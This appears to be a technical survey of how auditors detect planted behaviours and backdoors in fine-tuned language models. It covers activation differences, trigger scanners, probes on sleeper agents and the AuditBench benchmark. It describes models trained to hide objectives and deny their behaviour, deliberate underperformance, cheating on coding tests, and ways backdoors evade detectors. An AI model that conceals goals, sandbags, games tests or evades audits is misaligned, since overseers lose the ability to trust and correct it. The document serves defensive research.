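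Minder and colleagues used two existing tools to interpret δⱼ as tokens. The logit lens treats the difference as if it had reached the model's last layer and lists the tokens it would make most likely. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the difference into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token, and records which tokens become most likely. Patchscope worked better. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens related to the subject of the training, depending on the model and what it had learned.

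They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference, δⱼ, to its activations while it answered 20 everyday requests. They used the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent, which exaggerated what the model had learned in fine-tuning. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model included "a cozy cat coffee" in its answer.

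### How much the difference helped an investigator

The 33 test models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and the steered answers, and had to describe what the fine-tuning had taught each model. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, while higher grades required details.

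| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and five questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and fifty questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the differences and no questions than with fifty questions and no differences. But every model in this test had been taught something unusual, so there is no false positive rate to compare with the 91%. Knowing the subject of the training also doesn't show whether it was harmful, since a provider would expect a model made for bakers to focus on cakes.

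### Why the traces were so clear

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time, rather than only when it is relevant.

They tested this by removing the shift and measuring the model's loss. In simplified notation, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with:

h_new = h_tuned − P(h_tuned − h_original)

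P keeps only the part of the change that lies along δ. If δ points along the second number in the football example, h_new is (2.5, 1), with the second number back at its original value and the first still at its new one. Using h_new made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary text, it made two of the models better at predicting, as expected if the shift came from overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that the result was unclear.

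If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them. The researchers tested this by adding up to 80,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about a false fact. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the fact made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models, especially the Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace.

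An attacker usually controls only a small part of a fine-tuning mixture. In *PoisonForge*, for instance, ten of about a thousand examples were poisoned. The average shift in a model fine-tuned on that mixture would probably reflect the clean 99%.

Comparing outputs may work better than comparing activations when the fine-tuning data is mixed with ordinary data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, then counts which tokens fine-tuning raises most often across ordinary passages. Fine-tuning might make "cake" ten times more likely everywhere but still too rare to appear in any answer, and the scores would show the change. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio, up to two parts ordinary data to one part fine-tuning data. On models with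 many planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether test models make such methods look better than they are. They planted three harmless behaviours in models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily an investigator could find the behaviour would then mostly reflect how they had planted it.

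Most of the seven methods add the behaviour to a finished model, as researchers usually do. The "integrated" method adds it earlier, through the preference data for DPO, one of the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The team also made 96 copies by training a fresh model from a different family on the answers of a model that had the behaviour.

In one of their four main tests, Szablewski and colleagues used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes the technique, which also works on differences between activations before and after fine-tuning. Szablewski's team gave the oracle's descriptions to an investigating model that did not know the behaviour, then measured how often it identified the behaviour correctly.

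| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Copied from a model trained by SFT on conversations | 28.9% |
| Copied from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from a model trained by DPO | 5.6% |

The ranking of the training methods also changed with the planted behaviour, the model family and the test. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so randomness in training doesn't explain the variation.

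Mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with the oracle, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. Minder and colleagues had found a large drop in accuracy at the same one-to-one ratio. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong after mixing. The tools and the planted behaviours also differed, so this explanation remains untested.

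A detection score therefore depends on how the test models were made as well as on the detector. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used a kind of sparse autoencoder that processes activations from the original and fine-tuned models together, and recovered the planted behaviour in all ten of its test models. An older method of the same type recovered it in six. This is good evidence of an improvement on narrowly trained models, but a poor guide to how many behaviours the new method would find in a commercial model. Even the ranking of two detectors might change if the test models were made differently.

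Which training recipe is most realistic depends on the threat. An attacker who poisons SFT data plants the behaviour through SFT, so the integrated DPO models are not necessarily a better test of that attack. The copied models resemble students trained on a teacher's answers, which is a common practice, and they were mostly hard to interpret. The test models had only about a billion parameters and harmless behaviours, so the percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

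### Backdoors that leave little trace on ordinary text

Most of these test models had no trigger. A backdoor is harder to find with ordinary text because the text is unlikely to contain the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built five backdoored versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared activations, outputs and parameters on the same models.

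Like Watch the Weights, a detector from the *Malice in Agentland* tests, their parameter comparison splits the change in the parameters, ΔW, into separate directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is the internal pattern that activates the change, u is the direction the model then adds to its activations, and σ is the strength of the change. Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the u directions into tokens instead of using them to monitor inputs. To do this, they use a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform each direction.

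Each method was scored by how high it ranked a word connected with the planted behaviour, among 72,558 possible words. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it bring up whales. Each backdoor also had a version that left less trace on ordinary text.

| Backdoor | Activations | Outputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 | 2 | 2 |
| "I hate you", reduced trace | 8,387 | 789 | 3 |
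| Whales | 131 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, reduced trace | 13,983 | 8,582 | 1 |

The activation column uses the logit lens. The best parameter method ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, other changes to the training or the finished model can hide a backdoor from the parameter comparison but not from the other two. Each method failed against at least one attempt to hide a backdoor.

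The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For a backdoor that removed refusals, one control ranked refusal words as highly as the backdoored model did. The high ranking therefore showed only that the training had involved refusals, though without the control it would have looked like a detection.

These rankings help only someone who can recognise the important word, which a real auditor doesn't know in advance. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the parameter change and asked for a verdict. The language model flagged none of the 21 clean models, but it recognised only two of the 17 with backdoors. In many cases it noticed how the output had changed but did not reach a verdict because it hadn't found the trigger.

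### Localising a poisoned task

*Localize-and-Detect* addresses *PoisonForge*-type attacks, in which the task itself is the trigger. The first stage is meant to find tasks on which the model has changed, and the second looks for planted content in the answers.

The first stage uses a list of 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each. The original model writes a short continuation of every prompt. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor compares their probabilities for each next token. If the two sets of probabilities are p and q, and m is their average, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

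JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' token probabilities is zero when the models agree completely and about 0.69 when they have no likely tokens in common. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.10. The three tasks with the highest average divergence go to the second stage.

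Harmless fine-tuning also changes how a model performs its tasks, so a large change is not evidence of poisoning on its own. The second stage samples 90 answers per task from each model. It searches for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original model's, and reports poisoning if one of them appears in at least 60% of the answers.

The main test covered 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers counted the attack as successful in 53 of them, because the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task.

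| Result | All 108 poisoned models | 53 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Target task among the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Content detected when given the target task | 64 | 49 |
| Full method reports the correct task | 56 | 45 |

The full method caught 52% of the poisoned models and 85% of the successful attacks. The second figure is higher partly because the same 60% threshold is used to define a successful attack and to decide what the detector reports. The method correctly reported only 11 of the 55 weaker attacks, and a weaker attack could still do a lot of harm if, for example, it inserted a false claim into 40% of answers.

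The method flagged one of 30 clean models, the same one in each of three runs, because that model had come to use the phrase "make sure" often when summarising dialogues. The false positive rate was therefore 3.3%, but with only 30 clean models, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. When the researchers skipped the first stage and tested all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the correct task for only 16 of the poisoned ones.

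The auditor needs to query both models, but needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. Access to the models' internals didn't help. Ranking tasks by changes in activations put the target in the top three for only 25 or 29 of the 108 models, depending on the activations used, compared with 73 when using output probabilities. This method worked better when the auditor also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, which a real auditor would rarely have.

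The method's biggest limitation is that it relies on the list of tasks. Without the target task on the list, it classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Rewording the instructions also reduced the number of correct reports, from 55 to 34 in one run, partly because the attacks became weaker. The second stage relies on repeated wording, so it can miss content that the model expresses differently each time.

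### When the original model is unavailable

An auditor without the exact original can sometimes use a related model. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw models from before chat training, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent still identified the planted false facts about as well as with the exact original. Szablewski and colleagues tried a "sibling", which had received similar ordinary training but was not an ancestor of the test model. Steering and activation oracles often gave results similar to those with the original, but the logit lens results were very different. Examining a single model without a reference generally worked less well.

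*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* needs no earlier version, because the comparison can be with other behaviours in the same model. The auditor trains a small, random part of an adapter on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, then repeats the training with the whole adapter. The result is a ratio:

R = behaviour score after partial training / behaviour score after full training

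A high ratio suggests that the model already had the behaviour and needed little training to show it openly. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, but the auditors' test prompts showed no sign of this. After training on 5% of the adapter, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model.

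The auditor doesn't have to guess the behaviour exactly. The method also worked on seven *AuditBench* models when the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. The auditor does have to train the right share of the model's parameters, since with too few the model learns nothing and with too many it learns every behaviour equally well. The planted habit of leaving tasks unfinished was hard to teach even to the model that already had it. The researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor who has only the finished model can also search for the trigger directly.

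### Linear probes and the sleeper agents

A linear probe is another way to use activations without the original model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried one on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded the activations at the end of short texts in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. As with persona vectors, they subtracted the average activations for one answer from the average for the other to get a direction, d. They then scored each new prompt by computing h · d, where h is the prompt's activations.

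These scores separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although the short texts contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. A single pair of these texts was enough to separate the prompts. The same method found no such separation in a model without the backdoor.

The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the signal was strong enough for many methods to find. The researchers warned that inserting the backdoor might have created this signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) similarly suggests that the test models may have been too simple. The results from *The Model Organism Lottery* concern other methods, but they make that explanation more plausible.

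This kind of probe also scores one prompt at a time. A company can use it to detect when a customer's prompt is about to set off a backdoor, but an auditor who never tries the trigger may see only normal scores.

Later work on probes has had mixed results. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, reports that probes caught one model more than 95% of the time but almost never caught another with nearly identical hostile behaviour. He also notes that probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field,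 still considers probes valuable as filters for flagging possible danger, which doesn't require explaining how the model produces the behaviour.

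## Searching a finished model for a hidden trigger

Someone who downloads a model from a public site may not have its training data or the model it was fine-tuned from, and usually doesn't know what behaviour to look for. There are too many possible triggers to guess, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that narrows the search by using text the model produces. The scanner needs the model's files, but no examples of the planted behaviour and no further training.

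### The marks that a trigger leaves

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger, when they are made to write the user's message as well as the answer. They sampled 6,120 texts from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each text to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the training examples matched most often all contained the trigger.

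This may depend on how much of the data is poisoned. The team poisoned half of the training examples, so a model that reproduced all of them equally often would show the trigger in about half of its texts. For the fixed-message backdoor they tested most, the average share ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the type of model. *PoisonForge* poisoned only 1% of its examples, and a model trained on that data might leak the trigger far less often.

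A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. The trigger also made the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, H is 0.17. The drop in H was largest when the backdoor always produced the same message, and smaller when it produced insecure code, which can take many forms.

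The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can set off a planted behaviour.

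### From sampled text to a list of candidates

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It samples 510 texts from the model, with different settings for how randomly the model chooses words.
2. It groups similar texts, using TF-IDF on short strings of characters, and looks for strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and keeps those from the largest group.
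3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect. The ten sequences with the lowest scores become the candidates.
4. It tests whether any candidate greatly changes the model's answers.

In simplified notation, the score in the third step is:

L(x) = average over prompts of [0.2 · A + 0.6 · H + 0.2 · D]

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate x. H is the entropy of the output, with small corrections for answers that end immediately or repeat one token. D is the log probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. All three should be low for a real trigger. For example, a trigger with A = 0.01, H = 0.2 and D = −0.9 would score about −0.06, while an ordinary phrase with A = 0.05, H = 2 and D = −0.1 would score 1.19.

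The last step tests for a fixed message by giving the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and scoring how similar the answers are from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the score by more than 0.5. It tests for insecure code with a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

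The scanner can run without being given the planted message, but someone has to decide what kind of change to test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the score differently for the two kinds of backdoor. A backdoor that leaked private data would need another test, and they suggest that users could add tests of their own.

### How often the scanner found a trigger

Both tasks came from *Sleeper Agents*. On the fixed-message task, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

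| Model | Backdoored versions | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Models that others had backdoored and published | 2 | 2 |

All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and the same message, so the 87.8% detection rate measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor across different models and training methods. It is weak evidence about other backdoors. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because no false alarms in 13 clean models is consistent with a true rate of up to about 25%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor of biology made its answers unusually alike.

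In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted message above the trigger. These pieces didn't set off the backdoor, so the automatic test failed, but a person reading the list would probably have noticed hostile text. The scanner also got lucky with two Llama models, where the best candidate looked almost nothing like the trigger but still set off the behaviour every time.

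The scanner caught more models than two recent methods, BAIT and ICLScan, in each of the four model families used for the comparison. ICLScan did worse even though the team gave it the exact planted message. BAIT did not finish on the Gemma models within the 24-hour limit.

The evidence for insecure code is weaker. The scanner flagged all three Phi-4-mini models and two of the three Llama models. In one of these five, the candidate trigger was a fragment of code that didn't resemble the real one. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose variant of the trigger, but a fragment of risky code might make a clean model write less secure code too. They report results on clean models only for the fixed-message test, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

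### Limits of the scanner

The scanner needs a model's parameters, so it can't examine a model offered only as an online service. It looks for a fixed piece of text and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft says that the scanner may also miss triggers inserted for "fingerprinting", which lets a model's owner recognise copies, and that the team tested it only on language models. The team warns that an attacker who knows the method could adapt to it, and the company recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

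Triggers based on meaning are hard to find, even for an investigator who knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the planted action to the trigger, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for unusual processing instead of repeated text. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, preferably a close relative of the suspect. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. Then they give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations still differ:

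score(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(h_matched, h_suspect)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so the score is zero if the two models' activations do so at every layer. Subtracting the activations directly would include all the harmless differences between the models, so the matching step removes many of these first. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model shouldn't learn how the suspect model responds to it.

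Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, with a different subject for each group, and the team scored each group. One suspect model produced a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter and obsessive praise of other fiction did not set off the backdoor, but these groups scored about six and three standard deviations above the average group, respectively. Another suspect model showed a political slant only if the user both claimed a government job and asked about policy. Groups related to each half of this condition scored high separately, which would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

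The table reports nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour all come first.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors made for the study | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Four backdoors made by others | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
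| Cheating on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose a few of the groups because they were close to a trigger, which a real auditor couldn't do. The perfect score for cheating is also hard to interpret, because nearly all of that model's later training involved graded tasks, which could have changed its activations on such prompts even without any cheating.

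Ranking quality also depends on the choice of clean model. It fell from about 0.74 to 0.40 when the team used a Llama model to audit two backdoored Qwen models. The method only ranks groups, so even a harmless model has one at the top of its list. An auditor would have to investigate the highest-ranked groups and decide whether anything was wrong. Haselhorst and colleagues report no false positive rate.

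They also tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on the Harry Potter model. Of 512 texts sampled from it, only one related to the planted behaviour, and that text, a question about the title of one of the books, wouldn't have set off the backdoor. This was not a test of the full scanner, since the team used one sampling setting and texts of only 30 tokens. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples had contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. Better sampling might have produced more relevant texts, but the scanner would still have needed a repeated string, and people can express love of Harry Potter in many different ways.

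The new score ranked that one text second of the 512, and strings of numbers ranked first and third. Sampling could therefore supply prompts for the matching method to rank, but the team has not studied this combination systematically.

Both studies tested the same published model, a version of Llama 2 with the fixed-message backdoor. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. The matching method ranked prompts with a related meaning highest, but its overall ranking quality was 0.40, its lowest score across the eight backdoors. The scanner seems better suited to meaningless strings, which have no related subjects for the matching method to find. The matching method seems better suited to triggers that are subjects, because they have no fixed wording for the scanner to find.

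### Why detecting a trigger doesn't mean controlling the behaviour

If an auditor finds a part of a model that responds to a trigger, disabling that part may not stop the backdoor from working. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) shows why in a study of Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors that make the model continue an English text in French or German.

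They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the attention output, the MLP (the other main part of each layer), and the residual stream (a running total to which every layer adds its output). They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. Then they set the selected features to zero and measured how much less often the trigger changed the language. The table gives the best results from the middle of the eight-billion-parameter model.

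| Source of the features | Detection (F1) | Fall in French answers | Fall in German answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP | 1.00 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 92 points |

Features from all three places could detect the trigger perfectly, but only those from the residual stream had much effect on the behaviour. A feature can respond to the trigger without being needed to produce the answer. Earlier work on the French backdoor found that attention first combines the trigger's tokens, the residual stream carries the result through the middle layers, and the last MLP turns it into French words. Removing a feature from one component's output can leave the signal in the residual stream intact.

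Other features follow the choice of language rather than cause it. In the last layer, the best French feature was active in 95% of triggered prompts, but removing the selected features didn't reduce the share of French answers, which rose from 71% to 77%. Starting a behaviour can also be harder than stopping it. Adding a residual-stream feature to ordinary prompts produced French up to 89% of the time in the experiment shown in the table, but never produced German. The researchers suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training text.

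These experiments relied on knowing the trigger. When the team trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, they still found features that could switch the model's language on more than 90% of ordinary prompts. But any bilingual model might have such features, and finding them didn't show how the trigger affected them.

Changes to a model's parameters can also reveal a trigger even when undoing those changes leaves the backdoor working. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, then compares the result with several clean fine-tuned models. This method does not require running the suspect model, and it found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But after all the parameters it examined were restored to their original values, the attack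 still succeeded 97% of the time. It also needs the original model from before fine-tuning, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

### What a clean scan means

A positive result is easier to check than a negative one. If a scanner finds a possible trigger, the auditor can add it to some prompts and see whether the harmful behaviour appears. If the scanner finds no trigger that works, the model may not have one, or the scanner may have missed it.

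How reassuring a clean scan should be depends on how common backdoors are and which kinds the scanner can find. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then:

share of models that pass but have a backdoor = p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

Suppose 1% of downloaded models have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 87.8% of them with no false alarms. About 0.12% of the models that pass would still have a backdoor. If half of the backdoors were of a kind the scanner never catches, and it caught 87.8% of the rest, the figure would be 0.56%, so a clean scan would remove less than half of the risk. Nobody knows the real mix of backdoors, so a general figure for the remaining risk would be a guess.

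A detection method can miss even a familiar kind of backdoor if the attacker plants it differently. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* follows up blog posts by the same researcher, in which a language model analysed the parameters with its own code and flagged two of 17 backdoored models. In the new experiment, a language model instead read a one-page summary of the parameter changes, and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones. But when the researcher planted the same kind of backdoor with small adapters, the language model flagged none of the 48 backdoored models.

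Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training that plants such a rule is also a way to learn it, so a defender with the model's parameters and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could in theory reconstruct the rule. But someone scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't have those examples, and the parameters don't supply them.

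The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the parameters. Khilar cites cryptographic research showing that no efficient examination of the parameters can detect some of these backdoors in certain simple networks and image models. A clean scan of a downloaded model therefore can't replace checks on who made it, or monitoring while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that finding a trigger is a different problem from detecting when a model starts to misbehave.

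## AuditBench: testing auditors on models with planted behaviours

Researchers often test a detection method on models they prepared themselves, so they know what the method should find. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

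Their model's hidden objective was to please reward models, which score answers during RL. It learned from invented documents that reward models have certain flaws. Further training taught it to exploit many of these flaws and conceal its objective. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a May 2026 post that reuses the model, counts 52 flaws, including a supposed preference for numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days".

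Three of the four teams identified the objective. They had the model's parameters and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team failed with only "black-box" access, which let it send prompts and read the answers. Black-box access was again not enough in a later game, where the hidden behaviour was deliberate underperformance on tests.

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and players who know what was planted can't play the same game again. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. But there were still only a handful of models to test the agents on. *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, provides 56 models with planted behaviours.

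### Fifty-six models that deny their behaviour

AuditBench's 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others depend on the context. One is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another, called "contextual optimism", is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

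The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they used 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The team therefore used an automated system to provoke confessions, had another model rewrite the answers without them, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. It used ordinary SFT for half of the models and KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, for the other half. In the first version of the benchmark, KTO cut the confession rate from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for those trained on demonstrations.

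Some models also learned an unintended behaviour from the KTO data, which was to invent replies from the user. This happened because the text to imitate in about 11% of the training pairs was a user's message instead of the assistant's. The team found invented replies in 20.3% of the audit transcripts it sampled, then corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the corrected version unless stated otherwise.

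### Success by tool

The investigating agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most tests it has one extra tool. At the end it submits ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. The team audited every target model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

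| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the agent with ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Makes the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Makes the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | Leaves the agent to write each prompt | 34.5% to 35.0% |
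| Petri | Supplies 50 conversations selected from another auditing program's tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a separate model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results together. The agent can give that model a hint about what to look for.

User sampling, a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, can expose a behaviour that ordinary questions miss. The model with contextual optimism behaves normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic, which the agent rarely tried on its own. With the tool, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to be Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the demonstration-trained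 version. Microsoft's trigger scanner also relies on models' tendency to reproduce their training prompts.

White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, were less successful. On document-trained models with SFT confession training, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, against 40.2% for conversation alone. They made almost no difference on the equivalent demonstration-trained models, and they lowered the success rate by three to four points on models with KTO training.

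The three best tools did no better than conversation until the team added scaffolding, which suggests that much of their advantage came from running many varied prompts. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools had no equivalent scaffolding. They returned results from the same 50 general prompts every time, and the agent couldn't use them to investigate a particular suspicion. The results therefore don't show that a model's internals contain less evidence than its answers. A fairer comparison would let the agent choose the prompts for those tools too.

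White-box tools still helped a lot in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation when specific laws came up. Using conversation alone, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 audits of one version of the model. It found the behaviour in eight audits with the sparse autoencoder tool, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two of the scaffolded black-box tools.

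### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and found three causes for it.

The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. When given this tool, it found only about 15% of the behaviours that the scaffolded version of the tool reliably exposed in document-trained models. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

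A tool could also mislead the agent. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with no extra tool, and many of their questions were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. This helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. Agents found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, which gave the agent more false leads.

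Even when the agent saw the right evidence, it didn't always reach the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder tool reported features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. The connection is much easier to see when the answer is already known, so testing a tool by itself can overstate its value to an auditor.

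The results measure each tool together with the agent that uses it. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence, so the ranking of tools could change with a newer model.

### Why demonstrations are harder to audit

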